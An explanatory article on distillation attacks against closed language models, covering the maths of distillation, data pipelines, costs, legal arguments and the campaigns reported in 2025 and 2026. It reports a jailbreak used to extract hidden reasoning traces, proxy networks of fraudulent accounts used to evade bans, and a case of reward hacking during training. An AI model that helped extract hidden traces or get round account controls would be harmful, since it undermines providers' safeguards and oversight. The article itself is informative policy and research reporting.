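# Distillation attacks on frontier language models, and why topic-based classifiers miss them

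## What distillation is and when it is called an attack

Distillation means training one machine-learning model, called the student, on the outputs of another, called the teacher. Developers routinely distil their own systems, mostly to get a smaller, cheaper model that performs nearly as well as the original. A distillation attack is distillation without the permission of the teacher's developer, typically by a company building a rival model.

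The teachers discussed here are closed language models, such as OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, which nobody outside the companies that own them can download. Customers use them through a chat page or an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send a prompt and receive a response. A prompt and its response together are called an exchange. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces its answer one token at a time. Many current models also write out their working, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. Providers often hide this trace or show customers only a summary.

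In early 2026, all three companies published accounts of what they believed was distillation by Chinese developers, and by April the practice had come before the Senate Judiciary Committee. The exchanges used for distillation can be about almost anything. A request to solve a geometry problem or tidy a spreadsheet becomes distillation only when someone adds the reply to a training set, which happens later and on another company's computers.

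### Learning from the teacher's probabilities

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) named the method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, which covered image and speech recognition and built on earlier work by Rich Caruana. They noticed that the probabilities a trained classifier gives to wrong answers are informative. For example, a classifier is very unlikely to mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but it is still many times more likely to do that than to mistake it for a carrot. Because the label "BMW" alone leaves out this information, they trained the student on the teacher's whole list of probabilities, which they called soft targets.

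The same thing works for the next word in a sentence. Suppose the text so far is "The soup was too" and, to keep the arithmetic short, only four words can follow. The teacher gives "hot" a probability of 0.60, "salty" 0.30, "thin" 0.09 and "purple" 0.01. The untrained student gives "hot" 0.40 and each of the others 0.20. Write q for the teacher's probabilities and p for the student's. The loss, the number that training tries to make small, is the cross-entropy between them:

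L = −Σₖ q(k) log p(k)

where k runs over the possible words. With these figures (and natural logarithms) the loss is 1.19. It cannot go below 0.93, the value it takes when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

Hinton and his co-authors added one refinement. A network first computes a raw score z for each answer and then turns the scores into probabilities with a formula called the softmax:

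q(i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is the temperature, normally 1. A higher T makes the probabilities more even. At T = 2, the teacher's four probabilities become roughly 0.45, 0.32, 0.17 and 0.06, so "purple" now has some weight in the loss. They used the same high temperature for teacher and student during training, then set the student's back to 1. When they knew the correct answers, they added a second cross-entropy term for those, with a much lower weight. They multiplied the soft term by T² because its gradients shrink in proportion to 1/T², which would otherwise shift the balance between the two terms whenever the temperature changed.

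Hinton and colleagues trained a large network on a standard set of handwritten digits, and it made 67 errors on the test images. A smaller network made 146 errors after ordinary training, but 74 when they also trained it to match the large network's soft targets. They then removed every 3 from the images used for distillation. The smaller network still recognised most of the 3s in the test, missing 133 of 1,010, largely because the number that sets its bias towards answering "3" was far too low. After they raised that number, it got 98.6% of the 3s right. They chose the correction using the test set, which inflates the result a little. Still, the smaller network had learned most of what it needed to recognise a 3 from the large network's probabilities for images of other digits.

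### Learning from text alone

An API customer gets no such list. The provider's computers draw each token from the probabilities and send back only the finished text. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has built open models at the institute Ai2, points out in his Interconnects newsletter post *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that distillation in the strict 2015 sense is impossible through these APIs. He thinks "synthetic data" would be a better name for what people now do.

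What a customer can do instead goes back to Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, a paper on machine translation. They first applied the older method at every position in the sentence, matching the teacher's probabilities word by word. Then they tried treating the whole output as a single item. For a source sentence s and a possible translation t, the loss becomes

L = −Σₜ q(t | s) log p(t | s)

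The sum now runs over every sentence the teacher could conceivably produce, and nobody can compute it. Kim and Rush replaced it with one term, −log p(ŷ | s), where ŷ is the single translation that a search found to be about the most probable under the teacher. In a footnote they mention another way out, which fits the API customer better. The sum equals the average of −log p(t | s) over outputs drawn at random from the teacher, so a sample of outputs gives an estimate of it. Ordinary API responses are draws of roughly this kind. A customer who has collected N exchanges, with prompts sₙ and responses tₙ, can therefore minimise

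L ≈ −(1/N) Σₙ log p(tₙ | sₙ)

The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so training makes a response more probable by raising the probability that the student gives to each of its tokens, given the prompt and the tokens before it. Statisticians call this maximising the likelihood of the text. Developers use the same procedure to train language models on text that people wrote.

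The soup example shows what the customer loses. Suppose the API returned "hot". The last two columns of the table show how much one training step at temperature 1 raises or lowers the student's score for each word, up to a common factor.

| Next word | Teacher | Student | Push with full probabilities | Push after the one sample "hot" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hot | 0.60 | 0.40 | +0.20 | +0.60 |
| salty | 0.30 | 0.20 | +0.10 | −0.20 |
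| thin | 0.09 | 0.20 | −0.11 | −0.20 |
| purple | 0.01 | 0.20 | −0.19 | −0.20 |

Training on full probabilities raises the student's probability for "salty" and lowers it for "purple". Training on the single sample lowers both equally, although the teacher's probability for "salty" is thirty times higher. This error averages out over many samples. In a hundred draws the API would return "hot" about sixty times, "salty" thirty, "thin" nine and "purple" once, and the average push over those draws exactly matches the column for full probabilities. The average loss is again 1.19. The text-only student therefore has the same target as the student of 2015, but the distiller needs more exchanges because each one carries less information and more noise.

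Early evidence on how much has to be made up was encouraging for the distiller. Kim and Rush trained their student on a single translation of each sentence, which held, on average, only about 1.3% of the teacher's probability in their German and English data. Their best student still ran ten times faster than the teacher with little loss of quality. It also beat a baseline trained without distillation by up to 4.2 points of BLEU, a score for how closely a translation matches a human one. But a chat assistant faces a far wider range of prompts than a translation model does.

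The term has since broadened further. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) describes a current usage in which a developer who has a frontier model grade a student model's attempts is also distilling, even if the student never copies any of the teacher's text.

### Neighbouring acts

Distillation is different from model theft, although people often call it that. A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers fixed by training, has the complete model and can modify it. Helen Toner, who directs a security and technology centre at Georgetown University and once sat on OpenAI's board, said in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) that the weights of today's leading models probably take up several terabytes. She told the senators that a distiller cannot take a whole model this way. A distiller gets material for one part of their own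 training process and may be able to shorten or skip some phases of it, but still needs their own student model and has to pay for the computing.

A distiller collects new text that the teacher produces on request, and does not normally recover the teacher's training data. Those data include scraped web text, examples that experts wrote for hire, and human ratings of answers. Hackers went after that kind of material directly in April 2026, when they took four terabytes from Mercor, a company that supplies training data to American AI developers. Toner does allow that if distillation let a developer recreate a competitor's training set, the law might treat that as acquiring a trade secret by improper means.

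The third related practice, using a model's help to build a rival model, is easier to confuse with distillation because it happens through the same API and often breaks the same contract. For example, an engineer at a rival company might ask Claude to debug the program that trains the rival's model. The engineer runs the code Claude returns but doesn't add it to the training set, so the new model learns nothing from Claude's way of answering. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5, a passage of which appears in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, lists measures against distillation attempts separately from those that limit help with building frontier language models. Requests for that help are by definition about AI, while exchanges collected for distillation may be about unrelated subjects, such as soup.

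The boundary of distillation is less clear than these examples suggest. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Lambert describes a common sequence. A developer uses a GPT model to generate an initial set of data and trains a small specialist model on it, such as one that turns PDF files into clean text. The specialist then processes a very large number of documents, and the developer trains a new model from scratch on the result. Lambert asks whether this last model is distilled from GPT, and leaves the question open. GPT's outputs influenced all of its training data through the specialist, but it may not have trained on any of those outputs directly.

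### Authorised and adversarial

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, tries to distinguish authorised from adversarial distillation in its issue brief *Adversarial Distillation* (2026). The brief defines authorised distillation as taking place within a company or under the permissive licence of an open model. Adversarial distillation "often involves covert or indirect access" by malicious actors who see only the teacher's outputs, and it often breaks the developer's terms of use. Because both features are only "often" present, this definition describes typical cases and leaves some others unsettled.

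Distillation is uncontroversial when a developer uses its own model as the teacher. Google, for example, distills its fast, inexpensive Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models. Such a developer also has the teacher's weights, so it can use the teacher's full output probabilities or even its internal activations, while an outsider has only text.

A customer with permission to distil a closed model fits neither half of the definition, because he works outside the company but is not an intruder. Wildeford, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, points out that OpenAI and Google Cloud offer their customers official ways to distil models. Contracts permit other uses as well. OpenAI's *Business Terms*, which seem to predate its current agreement, let customers use outputs to fine-tune OpenAI's own models, or to build classifiers that they kept to themselves. Anthropic's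 help article *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* allows tools for sentiment analysis, summarisation and search, so long as they do not compete with Anthropic's own models. The same article prohibits "using Outputs as training targets for models", which, read literally, would rule out most of the tools it allows. The Forum's introduction mentions distillation that developers "authorize", and the sensible reading is that distillation with permission is not an attack. But then each company's contract decides what counts as an attack, and the same training run could be authorised at one provider and adversarial at another.

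A customer who signs up under his real name, pays the full price, asks ordinary questions and trains a competing chatbot on the answers has broken his contract. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* bar customers from using the service to train competing models without approval, and the OpenAI services agreement of May 2025 has a similar clause. By the Forum's description, his conduct is adversarial because it breaches the terms, but it lacks the other adversarial feature, covertness. Such conduct is, or at least was, common, and Lambert writes that these clauses have largely gone unenforced. Elon Musk answered "Partly" when OpenAI's lawyer asked him in court whether his company xAI had distilled from OpenAI.

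It is hard to find a law that this customer has broken, at least in the United States. Sokhansanj considers four possibilities. A copyright claim fails because distillation copies no software, and copyright does not protect text that a model generates without enough human authorship. Patent law fits poorly, and the companies have not invoked it. Trade-secret law does not cover ordinary outputs, because anyone with an account can obtain them. The fourth is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking statute. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), using permitted access for a forbidden purpose is generally not enough to violate it. The answer could be different if the distiller used false identities or opened new accounts to get round a ban. On this view, the legal wrong lies in how the distiller gained access, and his use of the text is a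 matter of contract.

In the last case, the model developer never had an account. Suppose a business has used Claude for a year to answer its customers' emails and sells the logs to the developer. Both Anthropic and OpenAI give customers ownership of their outputs, but Anthropic also forbids them to support anyone else's attempt to train a competing model, so the seller may well be in breach. The buyer signed nothing. Hartford, who develops open models, argues in *Demystifying OpenAI's Terms of Use with Regards to Dataset Licenses* that once the data exist, OpenAI's restrictions do not pass to whoever acquires them. This argument has no legal authority, but it follows the ordinary rule that a contract binds only the people who made it. The Forum's phrase "indirect access" still seems to cover the buyer, who is perhaps an adversarial distiller despite having broken no agreement and using only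 exchanges that were genuine customer service when they took place.

### The quarrel over the word "attack"

Lambert calls "distillation attacks" a "horrible term". He accepts that some Chinese developers have used tricks to extract material from APIs that the providers meant to withhold, especially reasoning traces, and he wants that stopped, but he would call it jailbreaking or abuse. He worries that people will come to apply the label to all distillation, which academics and small companies depend on. He also worries that a law written in alarm will hurt these groups more than it hurts anyone in China.

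Lambert goes further in Interconnects. He writes that if Chinese developers were simply paying for tokens and using the API as intended, the terms would forbid it, but he would not have "a lot of sympathy" for companies seeking government action. He assumes that the developers in question are doing more than that. His objection therefore applies to paying customers who use the API as intended but violate the terms, and not to anyone who breaks in. OpenAI's *Business Terms* lend the objection some support by listing "model extraction or stealing attacks" in a separate clause from training a competitor on outputs.

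The providers have two replies, the first of which concerns the terms on which they sell access. According to the Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI told a House committee in a memo that the Chinese company DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on capabilities that American developers had paid for. Anthropic likewise objects to customers using its infrastructure and investment to build direct competitors. An article in Just Security explains that the companies spend billions on training and try to earn it back through subscriptions and API fees. A customer who uses the outputs to build a rival product has bought them at a price set on the assumption that he wouldn't. This is a fair complaint about a breach of contract, but a weaker argument for treating the breach as theft. Sokhansanj adds that the companies themselves built on open-source software, published research and other people's writing.

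The other reply is about safety. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the announcement that did much to spread the phrase, Anthropic argues that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, such as those against help with biological weapons. Anthropic also cannot monitor what people do with the copy. If this is right, it counts against Lambert's distinction, because a student trained by an honest, paying customer would be as likely to lack the safeguards as one trained through fake accounts. The same concern would apply to a student trained on purchased old logs, and to a capable model that a competitor trained from scratch without safeguards.

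Distillation could plausibly remove safeguards, since a student model learns to refuse dangerous requests only if its training data contains refusals or its developer adds them separately. But Anthropic's announcement includes no measurements of this. Sokhansanj proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, find out whether distillation removes safeguards or passes them on, and whether it improves dangerous capabilities much.

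## How model outputs become training data

Researchers who distil openly have published most of the procedure. They assemble prompts, collect the teacher's responses, remove duplicates and bad answers, and train a student on the rest. The student is normally an existing model that its developer has pretrained, which means trained to predict the next token across a very large body of text. The distiller then trains it a little more on the collected exchanges, a step usually called fine-tuning, using the text-only loss described above. Many developers follow this with reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts tasks and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely.

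### Collecting prompts and responses

A distiller can start with very few prompts. In *Self-Instruct* (2022), Wang, Kordi and colleagues began with 175 tasks that they and their labmates had written. They showed OpenAI's GPT-3 eight tasks at a time, normally six written by people and two from its own earlier output, and had it write new ones with example inputs and answers. They added a new task to the pool only if it scored below 0.7 against every task already there on ROUGE-L, which measures the overlap between two texts from 0 to 1. The pool grew to 52,445 instructions with 82,439 worked examples.

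Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3 on this material, so teacher and student were the same model. GPT-3 had little new to learn about the world from its own text, but it learned to follow instructions. Its score on 119 kinds of task absent from the training data rose from 6.8 to 39.9 out of 100. A version OpenAI had trained with human demonstrations and private user data scored 40.8.

A few months later, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (*Alpaca*, 2023) used the same 175 tasks to transfer behaviour from one company's model to another's. The teacher, a stronger OpenAI model called text-davinci-003, produced 52,000 instructions and answers for under $500 in API fees. The researchers used these to fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA, which took three hours on eight processors and cost less than $100. In a blind comparison, five of the researchers preferred the answers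 of the resulting model, also called Alpaca, 90 times and the teacher's 89 times. They conceded that this test was small, and they restricted Alpaca to academic research, partly because OpenAI's terms prohibited using its outputs to develop competing models.

Distillers can now draw on much more existing material. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) tested 27 sources of programming questions, 21 of maths and 14 of science, including web forums, competitions and textbooks. They had the same teacher answer questions from each source and fine-tuned a separate student on each set of answers. It made little difference whether a person or a model had written the questions. The student trained on the best model-written maths questions averaged 58.8% on the maths tests, compared with 58.5% for the best human-written questions.

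One study found that a distiller can get more training data from each question by asking it repeatedly. Because the teacher model samples its tokens at random, it will usually solve the same problem in different words and sometimes by a different method. The study's final recipe collected 16 answers per question.

### Throwing out bad responses

Collections of this size contain many repeats and mistakes. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), which documents an Nvidia model, describes a typical clean-up of programming data. The developers removed roughly 24% of the prompts as duplicates and ended with about 165,000. They used GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, as the teacher. If a problem had tests, they ran the teacher's code and kept only the responses that passed. For other problems, they generally preferred longer reasoning traces, assuming these were more thorough. This left 4.2 million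 traces, or about 25 per prompt.

Sampling several responses and keeping the correct ones, called rejection sampling, is common, but the evidence that it helps is mixed. Guha and colleagues generated 63,200 answers, used various filters to cut them to 31,600, and compared the student models trained on each set. For maths, no filter did better than discarding half at random, and one that used a GPT model to verify the answers did slightly worse. That filter may have removed many of the hardest problems, which are the ones a teacher most often gets wrong. In *OpenMMReasoner* (2025), a project on reasoning about images, filtering answers by length lowered the average score from 55.2 to 54.2, and filtering by difficulty lowered it to 51.3.

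Student models evidently tolerate many errors in their training data. In *Self-Instruct*, Wang and colleagues report that one of them checked 200 of GPT-3's examples and found only 54% valid in every respect. Fine-tuning on GPT-3's examples still worked, and the researchers thought even wrong answers were useful because most had the right format or were partly correct. A distiller who can't check answers is therefore not at a great disadvantage.

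### Fine-tuning on 800,000 examples

DeepSeek distilled one of its own models in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It used reinforcement learning to train a large model to reason. It then had an intermediate version of that model answer reasoning prompts several times each, and kept the correct responses except those whose reasoning mixed languages or was hard to read. This gave about 600,000 examples. DeepSeek added some 200,000 more on writing, translation, factual questions and similar tasks, many from the training data of an earlier model.

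| Subject | Examples | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | 395,285 | 6,094 |
| Code | 211,129 | 7,436 |
| Science and engineering | 10,124 | 4,929 |
| Logic | 10,395 | 2,739 |
| General | 177,812 | 1,420 |
| Total | 804,745 | 5,355 |

AI research is not among the categories. DeepSeek used the set to finish training R1 and to fine-tune six smaller models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, four from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from Meta's Llama family. Each smaller model went through the data two or three times, with no reinforcement learning afterwards.

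DeepSeek also trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model directly by reinforcement learning instead of distillation. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that this model solved 47.0% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, while the distilled model of the same size solved 72.6%. The distilled model benefited from worked solutions that a model of its size would seldom have found by itself.

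Open projects soon improved on this recipe. Guha and colleagues assembled 1.2 million examples, of which 850,000 were maths, 250,000 code and 100,000 science. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on these examples, again without reinforcement learning, and it scored 53% on the 2025 AIME, compared with 38% for DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size.

### Final answers and reasoning traces

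A teacher model can supply four kinds of training data: final answers, reasoning traces, grades for the student model's own answers, and new tasks to train the student on.

A student model trained on final answers learns what a good response looks like. Alpaca learned to write emails and answer questions this way, and its answers also became short, like its teacher's. The final answer is nearly everything a student needs when the task is writing an email, because the email is the whole product, but the final answer to a hard maths problem may be a single number that leaves out the reasoning.

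Reasoning traces show how the teacher got there. Suppose the prompt asks for 17 × 24. From the answer alone, the student has to learn to go straight from the question to 408. A trace might first give 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, and then add them. The student can learn each of these steps more easily, and can reuse them in other multiplications. If s is the prompt, r the trace and a the answer, the loss for the whole response splits into two parts:

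−log p(r, a | s) = −log p(r | s) − log p(a | s, r)

When an example includes the working, the student learns to produce the working and then to produce the answer from it, which is usually much easier than producing the answer from the question alone. The student also has more text to learn from. DeepSeek's maths examples averaged about 6,000 tokens, and the student receives a correction at every token it trains on, whereas an answer without working might provide only five corrections.

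*DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) compared training on full reasoning traces with training on final answers alone. Jiang had Qwen3-14B answer 10,000 prompts on maths, programming and general subjects, then fine-tuned a smaller Qwen model on the responses. This student solved 67.8% of a set of 500 competition maths problems, while a student trained only on the final answers solved 31.4%. The second student's programming score was no lower, which Jiang attributes to finished code already containing the reasoning. The experiment probably exaggerates how much maths the traces taught, because the student model was already capable before fine-tuning, and training on thousands of bare answers may have taught it to stop showing its working.

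Traces also help train agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by running programs and reading the results. Each training example is then a recording of the whole job. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes recording edits, tool calls and test outcomes so that the model would learn to edit, run and test code. *SERA* (2026) trained a coding agent on 4,200 such recordings from the open model GLM-4.5-Air, and the agent scored 41.0%. An agent trained on only the tool calls from the same recordings, without the reasoning, scored 23.0%. *SERA* also found GLM-4.5-Air a much better teacher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although the two models were about equally good at programming. The researchers suspected that GLM's longer and more elaborate traces were part of the reason.

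These results support Lambert's assumption in Interconnects that traces are "disproportionately effective" at seeding behaviour in other models. But longer traces are not always better. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) found that student models can skip the middle segments of a trace during training and still benefit.

### Grades and new tasks

A teacher model can grade answers that the student model writes. For example, a developer might have the student write two replies to a request for advice, ask the teacher which is better, and then train the student to prefer replies like the one the teacher chose. This method, called preference learning, is useful for work such as creative writing, where no program can check the result.

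DeepSeek produced training data at scale by having its own earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, compare pairs of responses. V3 judged each pair four times, with the order shuffled because a judge may favour whichever answer comes first. DeepSeek averaged the four scores and kept only pairs with a clear winner, which left 66,000. It then used these pairs to train a reward model, a separate network that learned from V3's judgements to score any response. DeepSeek could run this network as often as it liked, and used its scores in reinforcement learning.

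A known weakness of this method is that a student can learn to score higher with the reward model without getting better. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a run in which the reward kept rising while the model's performance on programming problems fell. For this reason DeepSeek used preference scores only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final stage of reinforcement learning.

As well as requesting scores, malicious actors may ask a model to explain how it grades, including how it spots errors and weighs different factors, according to the Frontier Model Forum. They can then fine-tune a student model on the explanation, which is a reasoning trace about judging. They may also submit the student's reasoning and ask the teacher model to criticise and improve it. In another method the Forum lists, the teacher and student answer the same prompts while a third model, called a discriminator, learns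 to tell their answers apart. Training then rewards the student for answers that the discriminator mistakes for the teacher's.

The fourth product is new tasks for reinforcement learning. Each task needs a question and a way to check the answer, and the check is often harder to obtain. DeepSeek, for example, had 7,655 problems from two programming-competition sites that did not publish their tests, so it asked another of its models to write programs that would generate them. It threw out tests that failed solutions it knew to be correct, then selected from the rest those that caught wrong solutions. An outside distiller could ask a closed model to help generate tests in the same way, and the student might never see a solution that the teacher wrote.

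The arithmetic of reinforcement learning explains why a developer would want a steady supply of tasks. In DeepSeek's method, the model attempts each question 16 times. On a task with a checkable answer, suppose for simplicity that a correct attempt earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. Each attempt i, with reward rᵢ, then receives an advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / (standard deviation)

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the 16 rewards. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If 4 of the 16 are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each correct attempt gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. The same happens if all 16 are right. Tasks are therefore useful only while the student solves them some of the time,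 and as it improves it needs harder ones.

A strong enough pretrained model can improve a lot from tasks alone. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero purely by reinforcement learning, without showing it any worked solutions, and its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

### Present practice

Recent pipelines combine these products and tend to rely more on reinforcement learning. In *Beacon* (2026), researchers tested an open 8-billion-parameter student model on public questions about images and kept those that were hard for it. They had Google's closed Gemini 3.1 Pro write solutions, producing about 15,000 reasoning traces that used code. They added 30,000 of the student's own correct answers to keep it from using code every time or forgetting what it could already do. After fine-tuning, they tested the student again and ran reinforcement learning on the questions that were still hard for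 it.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar order on a larger scale. A short round of fine-tuning establishes the response format and introduces some reasoning behaviour, which large-scale reinforcement learning then develops. Beam's developers trained two specialist models this way, one for reasoning and long tasks and one for alignment. They then merged the two by on-policy distillation, in which the student writes a response and the teacher provides its probabilities for that text. This method requires access to the teacher's probabilities, which a developer has for its own models but an API customer normally does not.

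If this trend continues, a developer copying a model may need fewer responses than DeepSeek's 800,000 for the student's initial training, and may use a closed model more to grade answers or supply tasks.

### What the responses would cost

According to Interconnects, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. At that price, the output tokens for a dataset about the size of DeepSeek's, with 800,000 responses of 5,000 tokens each, would cost $200,000, or 25 cents per response. A set of 15,000 responses of the same length, as in *Beacon*, would cost $3,750. *Alpaca*'s much shorter examples cost less than one cent each.

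The $200,000 leaves out several things:

- **Input tokens.** These add little if the prompts are short. DeepSeek's maths questions for reinforcement learning averaged 122 tokens, and 800,000 prompts of that length would cost just under $1,000. An agent that resends files and earlier steps with every request would use far more.
- **Failed samples.** If the distiller discards half the responses, the bill for 800,000 good ones doubles to $400,000.
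- **Filtering.** Running tests takes computing time, and a model that judges answers also costs money.
- **Training the student.** This depends on the student's size and on how much reinforcement learning follows.

The example also assumes that the distiller can read all 5,000 tokens. If the provider shows only a summary of the reasoning, the distiller gets a much poorer dataset.

DeepSeek's figures give some idea of how much of this cost is the price of access. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that creating its fine-tuning data cost $10,000, assuming a processor rents for $2 an hour. The comparison is loose because Fable 5 is a different model and Anthropic's price has to cover more than electricity and hardware. But a developer who already has a good enough teacher model can make this kind of data for far less than it costs to buy.

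### What the outputs leave out

For a company that wants a competing model, $200,000 is a small sum, but it does not buy a copy of Fable 5, because fine-tuning builds on what the student learned in pretraining. Taori and colleagues listed a strong pretrained model and good instruction data as two separate requirements, and OpenAI's model supplied only the data. Alpaca wrote fluently but got facts wrong. For example, it named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, although Dodoma replaced it in 1974. A distiller can add facts by asking about them, but 4 billion tokens is far fewer than the trillions that developers now use in pretraining.

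R1-Zero's AIME score rose fivefold during reinforcement learning, but its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, rose only from 87.1 to 88.8. This fits the view that training after pretraining mostly improves how a model uses what it knows. It is only indirect evidence about distillation, because R1-Zero did not learn from a teacher.

The student's size also matters. R1, which has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token, scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME. The student with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, and the one with 7 billion scored 51.3% when Guha and colleagues tested it. All three models had trained on the same 800,000 examples, but the students came from different pretrained models, so size does not account for the whole gap.

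The strongest model may not be the best teacher for a small student. Guha and colleagues compared R1 with QwQ-32B, an Alibaba model that scored 23 points lower than R1 on an engineering entrance exam and also did worse on other tests. Students trained on QwQ's outputs still scored about two points higher on average than those trained on R1's. Choosing a teacher is therefore partly trial and error, and a cheaper open model will sometimes be good enough.

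The Frontier Model Forum notes that a student's abilities depend partly on how many outputs the distiller obtains and how much compute is available for training. They also depend on what the distiller asks. Nearly all of DeepSeek's examples were a single question and answer, which *DeepSeek-R1* warns may have limited the model in longer conversations.

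## The campaigns reported in 2025 and 2026

American companies and officials have accused eight Chinese developers of collecting responses from closed American models to train their own. The eight are DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba, Zhipu (called Z.ai outside China), Xiaomi, SenseTime and StepFun. Most of the published figures come from Anthropic, which competes with these developers and has released little of its evidence.

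The accusations started in early 2025 with DeepSeek's R1. OpenAI claimed that DeepSeek had jailbroken its API, tricking a model into revealing reasoning traces that OpenAI wanted to keep hidden. Lambert, who recounts the episode in Interconnects, thinks fear of distillation probably also led Google to hide Gemini's traces.

In February 2026, OpenAI sent a House committee a memo accusing DeepSeek of free-riding. Google published a report on distillation the same month. According to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, both companies said Chinese firms were harvesting their intellectual property in coordinated campaigns. Anthropic made the same complaint on 23 February and named three companies.

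### The first three companies

Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is an average of roughly 670 exchanges per account, though Anthropic did not say over what period. MiniMax generated more than 13 million of them, aimed at agentic coding and the use of software tools. Moonshot generated 3.4 million on a wider range of tasks, including data analysis, computer vision and agents that operate a computer. DeepSeek generated about 150,000, less than 1% of the total.

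DeepSeek asked Claude to grade answers against a rubric, for use in reinforcement learning. It also gave Claude finished answers and asked for the reasoning that might have led to them. In other requests, it asked for inoffensive alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic suspects that DeepSeek was teaching its own models to steer conversations away from censored topics.

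Anthropic said it had identified all three companies with high confidence from IP addresses, request metadata, and signs of shared infrastructure. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms. Anthropic traced the metadata to specific researchers at DeepSeek and, in Moonshot's case, matched it to the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, it also compared the timing of the traffic with the company's public product roadmap. Anthropic released a new Claude model while it was still watching that campaign, and MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

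### Routes to the models

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so Chinese developers who want access usually go through a proxy network, which resells access from a large pool of accounts and hides who is sending the requests. Anthropic found one network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, with distillation traffic mixed with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic bans an account, the network replaces it with a new one.

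The US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI describe more routes in their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). Chinese developers also use cloud platforms that carry American models, and aggregators, which forward requests to many providers and obscure information about the sender. They also buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers, which costs them less.

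Some developers collect other people's exchanges with a model instead of sending their own requests. In its threat report of 10 September, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic accuses SenseTime of buying exchanges from intermediaries that had logged them. The trade in old logs therefore seems to be real, although these logs came from resellers and apps, and many of the users did not know that anyone was keeping them. Anthropic also accuses MiniMax of running its own proxy network behind a shell company. The service offers models from Anthropic and OpenAI but no Chinese ones, not even MiniMax's, and Anthropic concludes that MiniMax set it up to harvest exchanges. That is plausible, but an ordinary reseller would also have reason to offer models that its customers cannot buy directly.

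### The White House and Kimi K3

In April 2026 the US government itself accused foreign entities, mostly in China, of running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, made the accusation in a memo. PC Gamer, which relayed the Financial Times's report of the memo, also quoted the Chinese embassy's reply, which called the claim "pure slander". Kratsios also said that the campaigns let foreign developers release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

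Three months later, Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 to build Kimi K3, as The Insider reported in *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* (in Russian). Moonshot had presented Kimi K3 on 16 July. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was the largest open language model yet, and on several benchmarks it beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, though not Fable 5. Kratsios said that Moonshot had an internal platform that switched between several means of access to avoid detection. He also said that the company had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips, which American export controls restrict, and had used more of these chips in Thailand.

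Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that many researchers were unconvinced by the claims, citing a lack of evidence, and that some credited K3's technical innovations.

The public evidence came from K3's own answers. A screenshot circulated in which K3 called itself Claude, an assistant made by Anthropic. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, then published a statistical analysis in which K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its responses. Training on Claude's outputs would explain this, but so would training on web pages where people have posted their conversations with Claude. Anthropic later claimed that Moonshot had been passing some customers' requests to Claude. If so, some answers attributed to K3 might have come from Claude itself. Moonshot promised to publish K3's weights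 on 27 July. Tests on the weights can rule out that last explanation, because someone who runs K3 on their own computers knows which model is answering. The tests would not show how Moonshot obtained any Claude text it trained on.

### The September figures

Anthropic's September report covers seven companies and gives totals for five of them. The last column of the table shows each total divided by the number of days.

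| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
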